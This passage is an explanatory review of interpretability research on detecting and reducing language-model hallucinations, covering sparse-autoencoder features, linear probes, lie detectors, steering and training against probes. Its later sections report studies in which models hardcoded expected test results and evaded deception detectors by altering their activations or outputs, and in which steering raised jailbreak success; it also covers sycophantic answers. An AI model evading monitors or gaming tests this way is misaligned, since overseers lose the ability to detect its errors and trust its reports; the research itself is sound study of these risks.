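so the autoencoder has to describe each vector accurately with only a few features. Chen, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *HalluSAE*, used autoencoders that turn the 3,584 numbers in a layer of Google's Gemma 2 9B into 131,072 features, with only about 30 active at a time. Researchers work out what a feature represents by examining the text that activates it.

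Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, used sparse autoencoders to study how a model distinguishes familiar names from unfamiliar ones. They asked Gemma 2 models with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They discarded the cases in between. For each feature, they then calculated

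s = share of known names that activate it − share of unknown names that activate it.

Some features were active almost only for known names and others almost only for unknown ones. The best features made this distinction for all four types of name. One was active for the invented titles *20 Angry Men* and "Turquoise Submarine", and another for the real *12 Angry Men* and "Yellow Submarine". The clearest features were in the middle layers.

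To find out whether these features affect the model's behaviour, the researchers used *steering*. They added a multiple of a feature's direction d to the activations,

x_new = x + αd,

and checked how often the model declined to answer 100 questions about unknown names. Strengthening the unknown-name feature in the 2-billion-parameter chat model raised refusals to almost 100%. It even made the model decline to answer a question about a famous basketball player. When the researchers removed the feature's direction from the model's weights, refusals fell sharply. Strengthening the known-name feature reduced refusals only slightly overall, but in one case it led the model to make up facts about Wilson Brown, an invented player it had previously declined to discuss.

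When a model recalls a fact, certain components called attention heads copy information from the name to the position where the answer begins. Ferrando and colleagues also found that the unknown-name feature works partly by reducing these heads' attention to the name. The autoencoders were trained on the base model, yet the features also controlled refusals in the chat model, so fine-tuning apparently reused a distinction learned in pretraining.

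Steering was a strong intervention because the added vector was about twice the size of the activations. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. The experiments show that the features can cause a refusal or a false answer, but not how often they do so in ordinary use.

In 2025 Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic described a similar mechanism, in which a model refuses by default and familiarity with a name suppresses the refusal. If this is right, hallucination is a particular risk when a name is familiar but the model has little information about it, because the familiarity could suppress the refusal even though the model lacks the answer.

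A model can recognize a name without recalling every fact about it. In Calderon and colleagues' study, models often failed to recall facts they had stored, mostly about subjects they would probably have recognized. A detector that relied only on name recognition would miss these errors, so a probe trained on labelled answers has an advantage if it can also detect other signs.

### Sparse features compared with a plain probe

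Chen and colleagues tested whether sparse features also make better detectors. They gave each feature a score for how much it favoured the wrong answer over the right one,

C = s · d · (u_wrong − u_correct),

where s is the feature's strength, d its direction, and the two u vectors convert activations into support for the wrong and correct tokens. They kept the 100 features with the highest scores and trained a linear classifier on them. On 360 test examples similar to the training data, this detector reached an AUROC of 0.929, compared with 0.844 for HaloScope, the best of eight alternatives. On trivia questions the lead shrank to 0.804 against 0.789.

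The main comparison leaves out a plain regularized probe on the same layers, so the improvement could come from the choice of layers or the training method rather than the sparse features. The paper also reports accuracies of both 82.8% and 85.6% for what appears to be the same detector on the same test.

Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, found that a simple probe matched or outperformed 12 more complex designs. The probe, a logistic regression with a penalty on large weights, reached an average AUROC of 0.952 across three datasets and three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

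Most of the signal lay along one direction, the difference between the average activations for true and false answers. This direction alone gave an AUROC of 0.834, and removing it reduced the probe's performance to 0.499, which is chance level. The best layer was the 14th, 16th or 18th, depending on the model, but using the middle layer still gave 0.941. Answer length alone reached at most 0.610, so the probe was not just detecting longer answers.

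These scores are higher than those of the linear probes on long answers, but the task was easier because the models read ready-made true and false answers to the same questions instead of writing their own. Lee and colleagues limit their claims to this setting. Their results show that a complex detector should have to beat a well-regularized linear probe, but they don't show that a linear probe will reach 0.95 in a chatbot.

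Sparse features have shown a clearer advantage in checking answers against retrieved documents. *Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders* (Xiong, He and colleagues, 2025) introduces RAGLens, a detector that uses the features whose highest values in an answer were most informative about whether the answer departed from its source. RAGLens adds up a separate contribution from each feature, so a developer can trace a warning to particular features and to the words that activated them, such as an unsupported date.

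RAGLens reached an AUROC of 0.841 on one set of answers from Llama 2 7B, compared with 0.746 for the best earlier detector and 0.711 for a classifier trained on ordinary activations. Its lead over the best earlier detector was smaller on a second dataset with Llama 2 13B, at 0.857 to 0.842. The labels measured faithfulness to the supplied text, not factual accuracy.

The main benefit of sparse features may be that they help explain errors. Chen and colleagues found one feature linked to answers that wrongly gave the year as 1993, and another linked to confusion between pairs such as Tesla and Edison. A developer who sees such a pattern can look for its cause. However, each model needs its own sparse autoencoder, so starting with a plain probe takes fewer resources.

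### When a misleading association looks like knowledge

All these detectors depend on the model's internal activity differing between known facts and guesses. That difference can disappear if the training data contains a strong but misleading association, such as one between surnames ending in "kov" and Russian birthplaces. The association may hold for most people with such surnames but still lead the model to a false answer about someone born elsewhere.

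Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, studied this with profiles of 20,000 invented people. Each profile had six facts, including a birth city, a university and an employer. The researchers assigned each surname a typical value for certain facts and varied the strength of the association, ρ, from 0 to 1. With probability ρ, a person received the surname's typical value, and otherwise a random one. The chance that a fact with K possible values matched the surname was therefore

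ρ + (1 − ρ)/K.

At ρ = 0.9 with 100 possible values, this is about 90%. A model could guess correctly for about nine in ten strangers from the surname alone, so its confidence would be justified on average, but it would be just as confident when it guessed wrong. This can happen even if the training text contains no false statements.

The researchers trained small models, similar in design to GPT-2, on profiles of 10,000 of the people, each written in 50 different ways, and kept the other 10,000 people for testing. They then fine-tuned the models on questions about half of the people in the training group. The detectors they tried included measures of uncertainty and a linear probe on the layer that had worked best in training. Some detectors worked well at ρ = 0, but most performed badly at ρ = 0.9. The same happened when the researchers taught the profiles to SmolLM2, an existing model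 with 1.7 billion parameters.

Training the models to abstain did not solve the problem. Wang and colleagues added questions about unfamiliar people to the fine-tuning data, with "I don't know" as the answer. As ρ increased, the models declined fewer questions about unfamiliar people and recalled fewer facts about people they had learned about. Models with about 1 billion parameters did no better than models with 100 million.

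Wang and colleagues use a simplified mathematical model to show why confidence can be a poor guide to hallucination. Suppose that in one region of the data, 99% of the labels are +1 and 1% are −1, so their average is 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98. They prove that, with enough data and under certain technical assumptions, the predictions of a form of regression approach this average for new cases in the region. A detector that flags answers with confidence below a threshold τ as hallucinations will therefore miss the errors in this region for any τ below 0.98. The result extends to some very wide neural networks, but it covers only confidence thresholds, not trained probes.

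The team also looked for the pattern in existing models, using SimpleQA. To estimate how strongly a question and the model's answer were associated, they found the Wikipedia articles that mentioned the entities in each and calculated

J = (articles that mention both) / (articles that mention either).

As J rose, models became more confident and gave the same answer more consistently, even when it was wrong. The researchers measured only confidence and consistency in GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3 because they used both models through an online interface. They could also record the activations of GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. For questions with the highest J, most detectors, including linear probes, did barely better than chance on these two models.

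This second study is weaker evidence than the experiment with invented people, because questions with a high J may differ in other ways, such as their subject, and nobody changed the associations in these models to test the effect. A myth that a model learned from many web pages might be just as hard to detect, but Wang and colleagues didn't train any models on false facts.

A developer can check for this weakness by measuring how many errors the probe finds among those that follow a common association and, separately, among those that don't. If the probe finds 80% of all errors in a test set but only 30% of those that match a stereotype, there is a serious problem for people who don't fit the stereotype that the overall figure doesn't show.

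### Failures on new kinds of falsehood

Probes often work well on falsehoods that resemble their training examples. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested how well probes on Llama 3.3 70B work on other kinds of falsehoods. They collected true and false statements of five types: definitions, facts about the world, logical inferences, facts about fictional worlds and ethical behaviour. A probe trained on any one type generally worked well on the other four.

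The same probes almost completely failed to detect *sycophantic* answers, in which the model abandons its own answer to agree with the user. Probes trained on other types of truth reached an AUROC of only about 0.55 on these answers. The researchers first asked science and mathematics questions without any context, then asked them again as a user who claimed relevant expertise, such as a doctorate in mathematics, and suggested an answer. They compared cases where the model switched to the user's answer with cases where it didn't.

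They scored just as badly on a second test, in which the user asked the model to pretend to be dishonest. But this test counted true statements as lies because they went against the user's request. A probe that followed the facts perfectly would score close to 0, so a low score on it isn't evidence that a probe misses false claims.

A single probe trained on all the types together performed well on every one. The model's activations therefore contained a general signal that the narrower probes had missed. Ying and colleagues could explain how well a probe transferred by comparing its weights, w_A, with those of a probe trained on the new type, w_B:

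similarity = w_Aᵀ Σ w_B / √((w_Aᵀ Σ w_A)(w_Bᵀ Σ w_B)),

where Σ is the covariance of the activations in the new data. This gives more weight to directions in which the activations vary. It accounted for 98% of the variation in transfer, compared with 56% for ordinary cosine similarity. It can't replace testing, however, because w_B requires labelled examples of the new type.

Later training can also weaken a probe. In the base versions of Llama 70B and 8B, probes trained on other types of truth detected sycophantic answers with an AUROC of 0.74. In the chat versions, the AUROC fell to 0.62 and 0.59. Developers should therefore retest probes after updating a model, even if the questions stay the same.

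von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, examined what probes detect when they appear to detect lies. They instructed Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B to play 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician. The resulting 8,916 responses included a true answer, given as an ordinary assistant, and a false one, given in character, for each question and model.

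At first, most of the earlier probes seemed to work. But every false answer came with a character prompt and every true answer with an ordinary one, so a probe could succeed by detecting the prompt. The researchers therefore repeated the test with both answers placed after the same character prompt. Another test paired true answers that broke the instructions with false answers that followed them. For example, when the instructions asked for square brackets, the two answers to 7 + 6 were "(13)" and "[11]".

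The table gives AUROC for Llama 3.3 70B. Values below 0.5 mean the probe tended to give true answers higher suspicion scores than false ones.

| Training data for the probe | Each answer with its own prompt | Both answers with the character prompt | Truth against obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Truthful and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
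| Role-play with a motive to deceive | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| The model's reply to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| New probe by von Klinski and colleagues | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

All but one of the earlier probes scored below 0.4 on the obedience test. The exception scored 0.956, but only 0.196 when each answer came with its own prompt. Many probes had apparently learned to detect disobedience, because the honest answers in their training data were usually also obedient.

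The new probe is a logistic regression trained on simple facts about cities, translations and chemical symbols. The training data includes questions with instructions to give the wrong answer, so a true answer to them goes against the instructions and is unlikely. The probe's perfect score on the obedience test is therefore unsurprising, as the researchers acknowledge. Its score of 0.976 on the characters is more convincing because it was not trained on them.

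Other weaknesses probably remain. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on the obedience test and two similar tests, but scored only 0.171 when both answers followed the character prompt. Von Klinski and colleagues designed the characters to elicit false answers, not to fool the probes. An adaptive attacker could search for prompts that do both.

A good lie detector may still miss hallucinations. The study defined a lie as an answer that contradicts the answer the model gives as an ordinary assistant, and it left out questions that the ordinary assistant got wrong. When a model hallucinates, it typically has no better answer to contradict.

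Changing the language can also reduce a detector's performance. *CrossHallu* (Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman, 2026) tested six models on 772 questions in English and Arabic, with a detector that used changes between layers, attention patterns and token probabilities instead of a plain linear probe. Within one language, results varied widely between models. The AUROC was 0.829 for Aya 23 8B in English, but 0.570 for Phi-4-mini on a separate set of Arabic questions.

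Training the detector in either English or Arabic and testing it in the other language lowered its performance for all six models. The drop tended to be smaller in broadly multilingual models than in those built mainly for Arabic. The researchers had to rescale the measurements separately for each language, partly because token probabilities were generally lower in Arabic. A developer using an English detector on Arabic answers would therefore need a sample of those answers to adjust it and a labelled set to check whether it still works.

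## Using internal signals to correct answers and retrain the model

A probe can flag a false claim but cannot correct it. To reduce false claims, a developer can shift the model's activations towards the truth as it generates text, or use probe scores to retrain the model.

### Steering towards true answers

Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, noticed a gap in LLaMA 7B, an early open model from Meta. Probes on its activations were about 40 percentage points more accurate at recognizing true answers than the model was at giving them. To close the gap, they used TruthfulQA's 817 questions about common misconceptions:

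1. Turn the questions into 5,918 pairs of a question and a true or false answer, run each pair through the model, and record the output of every attention head at the last token.
2. Train a separate probe on each head. Many did no better than chance, but the best reached 83.3%.
3. Keep the 48 heads with the most accurate probes.
4. For each of these heads, subtract the average activation for false answers from the average for true ones. The result is the head's "truth direction", θ.
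5. While the model writes, shift each head's activation at every token:

x_new = x + ασθ,

where σ is the standard deviation of the activations along θ, and α sets the strength. The shift is the same for every token, so a developer can store it in the model's parameters at almost no running cost.

The best-known result is for Alpaca, a version of LLaMA fine-tuned to follow instructions, whose score rose from 32.5% to 65.1%. This score, which the paper's abstract calls truthfulness, is truthfulness multiplied by informativeness, so a model can't score well by always replying "I have no comment". For Vicuna, a similar model, truthfulness alone rose from 55.6% to 88.6% and the combined score from 51.5% to 74.0%, which implies that informativeness fell from about 93% to 84%. Stronger steering made LLaMA reply "I have no comment" more often.

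Putting example answers in the prompt improved LLaMA 7B's score more than steering did. When each method could use only 5% of the questions, the model scored 30.5% unaided, 43.5% with steering and 49.5% with example answers. Combining the two methods gave 51.4%, only about two points more than the prompt alone.

The same directions helped slightly on other tests. On questions that people typed into Google, accuracy rose from 46.6% to 51.3%. But the model only had to rank the true answer above a false one written by GPT-4, which is easier than writing an answer without errors.

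### Side effects of steering

Later comparisons have also favoured simpler methods. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) cites a benchmark on which prompting and fine-tuning often steered models better than interpretability methods did. In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), steered text scored 49.3 for coherence and prompted text about 88. Steering could match prompting for personality traits but was much worse at imitating public figures, which requires knowledge about them.

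Tests of factual accuracy can miss some of the harm caused by steering. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) reports that steering typically changed accuracy on two knowledge tests by less than 5 points, but made jailbreaks more successful. Two methods with the same aim can also have different side effects. *SteeringSafety* (2025) compared two ways of calculating a steering direction meant to reduce extrinsic hallucinations, which are claims the model adds without support, in Llama 3.1 8B. One also reduced intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the supplied text, while the other increased them. Steering only under certain conditions often worked about as well and had fewer side effects.

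*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports more favourable results. Steering restored near-normal honesty in models with malicious system prompts, without making their text less coherent or their other abilities worse. The most reliable methods accounted for how far the activations already pointed in the desired direction. Adding the same vector everywhere could work as well, but small changes in layer or strength sharply reduced its effect.

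A model instructed to deceive may well have learned the true answer, so steering could recover it. Steering can't supply a fact the model never learned, and *AmbiSteer* (2026) warns that any kind of steering may increase hallucination.

### Training a model to repair its claims

Inference-time intervention shifts every answer in the same way. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) instead trained a model to repair individual claims, using probes as graders. They work at Goodfire, an interpretability company with a commercial interest in the result. Goodfire later announced a model-training platform called Silico and included a reproduction of the method in the announcement, according to *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

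The model was Gemma 3 12B, an open model that Google released in 2025. The prompts came from the set Obeso and colleagues built for their own probes. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro labeled the training data by searching the web to check about 5 million claims in some 77,000 answers. It found support for 65% of the claims, marked 23% as unsupported and left the rest undecided.

The method has five stages:

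1. Locate a claim. One probe reads the model's activations and marks where each checkable claim begins and ends.
2. Score it. Another probe estimates the probability that the claim is false, and the system flags the claim if this is at least 0.7.
3. Choose a repair. In a separate prompt, the model learns that a grader has flagged the claim. It must decide whether to maintain, retract or correct the claim, then write a short passage to follow it.
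4. Score the repair. The system runs the repair through a frozen copy of the original Gemma. One probe on this copy scores corrections and another scores retractions. Both learned from Gemini's grades of earlier repairs.
5. Update the model. Reinforcement learning compares 32 repairs of the same claim and makes the better ones more likely. The main experiments used 360 updates.

The frozen copy also checks whether a repair is readable and specific. Unreadable repairs lose 0.2 points and vague ones earn nothing. A retraction can earn at most 0.65 points and a correction at most 0.95, because admitting uncertainty is easier than supplying the right fact. Maintaining a claim earns nothing, even if the claim is true.

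When answering a question, the finished system can generate 32 repairs for each flagged claim, choose the most common action and use the highest-scoring repair.

### What the 58% reduction contains

Prasad and colleagues report 58% fewer hallucinations on 999 test prompts. The table breaks down this reduction, using averages of the paper's three runs.

| Stage | False claims per answer | Contribution to the reduction |
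|---|---|---|
| Original model | 17.5 | |
| Retrained model, without repairs | 15.8 | 10 points |
| Retrained model, with repairs placed in the running text | 9.6 | 35 points |
| The same answers, after crediting the repairs | 7.4 | 13 points |

The last row subtracts about 3.1 false claims that the model repaired and adds 0.9 true claims that it wrongly changed. Without the detector, the retrained model makes only 10% fewer false claims than the original.

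The largest part of the improvement comes from the effect of repairs on later text. After a repair such as "actually, let me check that", the model makes fewer false claims in the rest of the answer. The total number of claims also falls, from about 64 to 59 per answer, but this drop is too small to explain most of the improvement.

Much of the benefit doesn't require reinforcement learning. The original model, using the same detector and with its own repairs placed in the text, achieved a reduction of about 31%. Fine-tuning on graded repairs increased the reduction to 39% in a single run. A developer with limited resources could start with the detector alone.

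The detector found 56% of the false claims (its recall), and 85% of the claims it flagged were false (its precision). The model corrected 22% of the false claims the detector caught, properly retracted 36% and mishandled the remaining 42%. Overall, it corrected or properly retracted only about a third of the false claims in its answers (0.56 × 0.58 ≈ 0.32).

Training also made false alarms more harmful. The original model kept 29% to 44% of the true claims that were wrongly flagged, depending on the run, but the retrained model kept almost none. This is probably because the reward scheme gave no points for keeping a claim.

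Some repairs introduced larger errors than the ones they addressed. In one answer, the model invented facts about *Eisner v. Macomber*, a real US Supreme Court case on taxation, and then retracted them by suggesting that the case didn't exist. In about 3% of answers, a mistaken repair disrupted the rest of the text. When a user asked about another real case, *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, the model alternated between discussing it and denying any knowledge of it.

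### Cost and quality of the evidence

Computing the rewards for the first 300 updates cost about $3,818. Prasad and colleagues estimate that using Gemini with web search as the grader would have cost at least $344,064, about 90 times as much. Their comparison leaves out the cost of producing the labels used to train the probes. At the same price per request, the searches for those labels would have cost roughly $58,000. With that included, the probes would still be cheaper, but by a much smaller factor for the first training run. The savings would grow if a developer reused the probes in later runs.

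On nine of ten standard benchmarks, the model's score changed by no more than one point after training. On the tenth, a test of general knowledge called MMLU, it fell from 69.2 to 67.2. These results are only weak evidence that training did no harm, because some of the baseline scores look wrong. For example, Gemma scored 23.3 on a mathematics test in Goodfire's setup, compared with 83.8 in Google's published results.

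A more serious limitation is that the same grading pipeline produced the training labels and the test results. If Gemini tends to mark a certain kind of false claim as true, the probes may learn to do the same, and the test results will count those claims as true too. The team checked more than 500 examples by hand with separate web searches, but the paper does not give an error rate for these checks.

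The test also didn't include Gemma with web search, the most common remedy, so it can't show whether the method works better than that. The model was small by late-2026 standards. The prompts were deliberately written to encourage errors, so the detector's precision would probably be lower in ordinary use.

### Whether training teaches the model to evade the probe

On LessWrong, some people call training against a detector "the most forbidden technique". *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability* describes the feared result, in which the model keeps misbehaving in a way that the detector misses. The developer would then lose a useful warning system and might believe that the model had improved.

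Earlier experiments gave mixed results. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) cites a study in which penalizing a probe's score made models less sycophantic. It also cites work by Cundy and Gleave in which training with lie detectors produced either honesty or evasion, depending on the setup.

Prasad and colleagues reply that their probe reads a frozen model. The model in training can't raise its score by rearranging its own activations, because the score depends only on the text it writes. They add constraints to keep that text natural and conclude that learning to make good repairs was easier than fooling the probe.

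Their results partly support this. With one repair per flagged claim, Gemini's grades improved along with the probe's reward. The share of detected errors that the model corrected rose from about 4% to 17%, and the share it properly retracted rose from 13% to 36%. This rules out a trick that works only on the probe, but the model could still have learned one that works on both the probe and Gemini.

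The reward came from the probes that grade repairs. The model therefore gained nothing by hiding false claims from the probes that detect them, which is the behavior critics most fear training will reward. With the repairs left out of the text, the detector found 62% of false claims in the original model's answers and 61% in the retrained model's.

Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues (2026), in *The Obfuscation Atlas*, give stronger reasons for concern. They trained models on coding tasks that the models could pass dishonestly by writing the expected test results into their programs. When also trained against a deception detector, some models evaded it by changing their internal activity and others by changing what they wrote. According to a summary of the paper, evasion was common unless the training included specific constraints. A frozen copy prevents the first form of evasion but not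 the second, because a model can still learn to write false repairs that the probe rates too highly.

People disagree about how strongly a reward pushes a model to change its activations. In the discussion of *No, detached linear probes won't save us*, one participant argues that the reward favours actions that don't trigger the probe, but doesn't favour disguising the activations behind a given action. Even if that is right, activations can shift for other reasons. The blog post *The Probe Went Silent* (bigsnarfdude, 2026) cites a result from Taufeeque and colleagues in which ordinary reinforcement learning, with no penalty from the detector, reduced the AUROC of deception probes on other kinds of text from 0.991 to 0.376.

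Increasing an internal reward can also fail to improve the result. *When Internal Feedback Goodharts* used features inside a robot's control model as a reward. Selecting actions with much higher rewards did not make the robot succeed at its tasks more often.

Critics also worry about losing an independent test. A commenter on *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* wants to reserve interpretability tools for checking whether training has worked. The post itself argues that the approach could be very useful for safety and that researchers need to study it to find out. *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* suggests a compromise, since the main danger is using up every reliable monitoring method by training on all of them. A developer could follow it this way:

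1. Compute the reward on a frozen copy of the original model.
2. Set aside a second detector, with labels from a different source, and never use it in training.
3. Ask people to check a sample of answers at regular intervals, without seeing the probe's scores.
4. Stop training if the reward keeps rising while the number of errors that people find does not fall.

### Fine-tuning on claims the probe accepts

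A probe can also select fine-tuning data, which avoids reinforcement learning. In *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning*, Newman and colleagues (2025) had a model write ten answers to each prompt and split them into short claims. A probe then used the model's activations to score each claim. They discarded the claims that the probe rated as false, joined the rest into new answers and fine-tuned the model on those answers. If no claims remained, the new answer was a refusal, such as "I'm sorry, I don't know much about" the subject.

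They describe the claims that the probe accepts as the model's "beliefs", although the probe learned from labels based on Wikipedia. The table shows results for biographies written by Mistral 7B, an open model from 2023.

| Fine-tuning data | Correct claims | Claims per answer | Abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.6% | 63.1 | 1.2% |
| Wikipedia text | 54.9% | 10.1 | 26.9% |
| Model's own claims, chosen at random | 53.4% | 12.5 | 28.5% |
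| Model's own claims, supported by Wikipedia | 69.5% | 11.2 | 27.6% |
| Model's own claims, accepted by the probe | 76.6% | 10.5 | 29.3% |

The probe selected more false claims for the training data than the Wikipedia check did, but models trained on its selections were more accurate. Their lead ranged from 0.1 to about 8 points across all three models and three subjects. A likely explanation, proposed by Gekhman and colleagues, is that training on true but unfamiliar facts encourages a model to guess. The claims that only the probe accepted also tended to be less detailed.

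About half of the improvement over the original model appeared even with randomly chosen claims, so shorter answers and refusals must account for much of it. Mistral's biographies also lost more than half of their correct claims, going from roughly 19 correct and 44 false claims to about 8 correct and 2 or 3 false ones, and the model declined to write nearly three in ten. That may suit a reference tool, but not a user who wants a full biography.

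Goodfire's system, by comparison, kept most of the detail in its answers, but it had to run a detector while writing them and sometimes try dozens of repairs. Newman and colleagues' models need nothing extra after training. They also have less opportunity to learn to evade the probe, because they write the candidate answers before fine-tuning begins and never receive the probe's score as a reward. Neither study rules out grading errors. Newman and colleagues used the same automatic checker to label the probe's training data and to grade the final answers. The checker counted true claims as false if the reference article didn't mention them.

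Some of the improvement carried over to new subjects. When Newman and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral on book and film plots, 68.6% of the claims in its biographies were correct, but it declined 44.5% of the requests. The method adds no new knowledge, so it may mostly teach the model to abstain on subjects where its knowledge is limited. Newman and colleagues warn that this could affect some groups more than others. A model with less information about women than about men, for example, might learn to refuse more requests for women's biographies.

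## Building a model whose computation can be read

Researchers use probes and sparse autoencoders to examine models that were not trained to be understandable. Developers can instead design a model so that people can read part of its computation. The main argument for doing so is that an explanation fitted to a finished model may not describe what the model computed.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) criticizes each of the usual methods of interpreting a model. A probe can find information in the activations that the model doesn't use to choose a word. Sparse autoencoders trained on the same model from different random starting points find different features. A model can write out plausible reasoning that has little to do with how it reached its answer. Two models with almost the same accuracy can also give contradictory explanations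 for the same input, so even a faithful explanation may be an accident of one training run.

The argument is weaker against experiments that change a model's activations. Ferrando and colleagues' steering experiments, for example, showed that a feature can cause refusals. In *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, a survey of readable designs, Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026) accept that such experiments give better evidence than probes do. They still object that findings about single components are hard to combine into an account of the whole model.

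### How a concept bottleneck works

A model with a concept bottleneck first computes how strongly each concept on a list applies to the input, then bases its prediction only on those values:

c = g(x), y = f(c),

where x is the input, c the concept values and y the prediction. A classifier for film reviews might score the acting, plot and music, then combine the scores into a verdict. If the verdict is wrong, a person can look for the score responsible, correct it and see whether the verdict changes.

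A strict bottleneck discards any information outside its list of concepts. This is a serious loss for a language model because no list covers everything that matters in choosing the next word. Gao, Meng and colleagues describe hybrid designs that add a side channel z to the concepts c, so that the output is y = f(c, z). The side channel recovers some performance but also lets the model bypass the concepts. A concept can also carry information that its name doesn't suggest, as in Madsen and colleagues' example of a "sports" concept that also carries information about gender.

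Language models normally turn the text so far into a vector h, then score each possible token y by multiplying h by that token's output weights, W_y. An additive bottleneck replaces h with a sum:

h̄ = Σ kᵢKᵢ + Σ uⱼUⱼ + ε.

Here kᵢ is the strength of labelled concept i, and Kᵢ is its direction in the model's activations. The second sum does the same for unlabelled concepts, which the model forms by itself during training, and ε is the remainder. Since the last step is a simple multiplication, the score splits exactly in the same way:

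score(y) = Σ kᵢ(Kᵢ · W_y) + Σ uⱼ(Uⱼ · W_y) + ε · W_y.

Suppose a model has to complete the sentence "The capital of Australia is". The table gives invented contributions to the scores of two cities.

| Contribution | Sydney | Canberra |
|---|---|---|
| "Tourism" | 3.0 | 0.5 |
| "National government" | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| "Australia" | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Unlabelled concepts | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Remainder | 0.2 | 0.3 |
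| Total score | 7.0 | 6.0 |

If Sydney and Canberra are the only candidates, the probability of Sydney is e⁷/(e⁷ + e⁶), or about 73%. The "tourism" concept causes the error, because it adds 2.5 more points to Sydney than to Canberra, and Sydney leads by 1 point. Suppressing the concept leaves Sydney with 4.0 and Canberra with 5.5, and raises Canberra's probability to about 82%.

The same edit can also turn a correct answer into a wrong one. Suppose the next question asks which Australian city attracts the most tourists, and the only difference is that "national government" now adds 0.2 to Sydney and 0.6 to Canberra. Sydney leads Canberra 6.2 to 4.1 before the edit, but Canberra leads 3.6 to 3.2 after it. A developer who suppresses a concept should also retest questions that the model used to answer correctly.

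The table doesn't explain why "tourism" was so active. The layers before the bottleneck computed its strength, and they are as hard to read as those of any other model.

Work on readable models may provide evidence that people can read part of a model's computation, that they can use what they read to find the cause of an error, or that fewer errors reach users. Each claim is stronger than the one before it, and evidence for one does not establish the next.

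### Steerling-8B

Steerling-8B is an 8-billion-parameter language model with an additive bottleneck. Madsen and colleagues, who reported on it in an August 2026 paper, work at Guide Labs, the company that built it.

To build a list of concepts, the team had a language model tag 44 million short passages with words for their subject, purpose and tone. They grouped the roughly 500 million resulting tags into more than 33,000 concepts, then trained a smaller model to label the whole corpus with them. Steerling learned these concepts from the labels during pretraining on 1.2 trillion tokens, and also learned about three times as many unlabelled concepts. The concept module makes up 4% of its parameters. For each token, the finished model uses at most 32 labelled and 128 unlabelled concepts.

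Users can trace what Steerling writes to the prompt, to concepts and to training data. For the prompt, the system estimates how much a score depends on each word, compared with a gap in its place. An ordinary chatbot never sees such gaps in training, so its response to one may mean little. The comparison is more meaningful for Steerling because it learned to write by filling in gaps. Tracing an answer to the prompt could help a user notice that the answer rests on a false statement in their question.

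The system adds up each concept's contributions over a passage. It also retrieves the training passages closest in meaning, but this does not show that they influenced the answer. In a test of the search index, the right passage was among the top ten results 96.8% of the time. The queries were passages from the index itself, so the task was much easier than finding the source of a new sentence.

Madsen and colleagues report that the base model scores within about 10% of the average of similar-sized open models that used 2 to 16 times as much computation. Their benchmark results give these averages:

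| Version | Steerling-8B | Average of the other models | Range of the other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, seven benchmarks | 51.6 | 57.8 | 48.2–67.3 |
| Tuned to follow instructions, six benchmarks | 33.6 | 45.4 | 27.9–55.4 |

The base model is about 11% below the average, but the version tuned to follow instructions, which is closer to what users talk to, is 26% below. The other models date from 2023 to 2025, so they are also well behind the leading systems of late 2026.

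These comparisons can't isolate the concept module's effect on performance, because the models also differ in their data and computation. To measure that effect, the team trained pairs of smaller models with and without the module and found a small penalty that did not grow with scale. There was no matching 8-billion-parameter model without the module.

None of the tests in the paper's evaluation and steering sections measures hallucination or the factual accuracy of free text. The closest are MMLU and GPQA, two multiple-choice tests on which Steerling scored 44.6% and 29.5% after instruction tuning. Random guessing would score about 25% on each. These scores don't show how often the model makes false claims when it writes, or whether it abstains when it should.

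The evidence that people can read the concepts is better. In a study of 100 concepts, nine people saw only the words most typical of each one. They recognized a clear concept in 55% of their responses and found the words incoherent or noisy in 17%. Raters then scored names for the concepts without knowing where the names came from. They gave automatically generated names 3.98 out of 5 for fit, compared with 3.50 for names written by people.

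The concept module also accounts for about 89% of the size of the output scores after instruction tuning, but this figure includes the unlabelled concepts. Someone would have to work out afterwards what those concepts mean, which the design was meant to avoid. In the Australian example, the module's share of the score for Sydney would be 6.8/7.0, or 97%. This share would stay the same if the labelled and unlabelled concepts swapped contributions, although a person could then read far less.

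Finding the cause of a factual error may be even harder, because the labelled concepts mostly describe a passage's topic. If Steerling gives the wrong year for a treaty, concepts such as "diplomacy" and "nineteenth century" could support the right and wrong years equally. The error would then come from the unlabelled concepts or the remainder.

### Steering Steerling's concepts

To suppress a concept, Steerling's steering method pushes the activations away from the concept's direction, starting at a chosen layer. It also lowers the scores of words that the concept favours:

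new score(y) = score(y) − s · max(0, W_y · e),

where e is the concept's direction, scaled to length 1, and s sets the strength. Without the maximum, the edit would raise the scores of words that point the opposite way. When Madsen and colleagues suppressed a publishing concept by plain subtraction, unrelated words such as "breakpoints" became more likely. The push in the earlier layers can also change the strength of other concepts, so the simple subtraction in the Australian example would no longer predict the result exactly.

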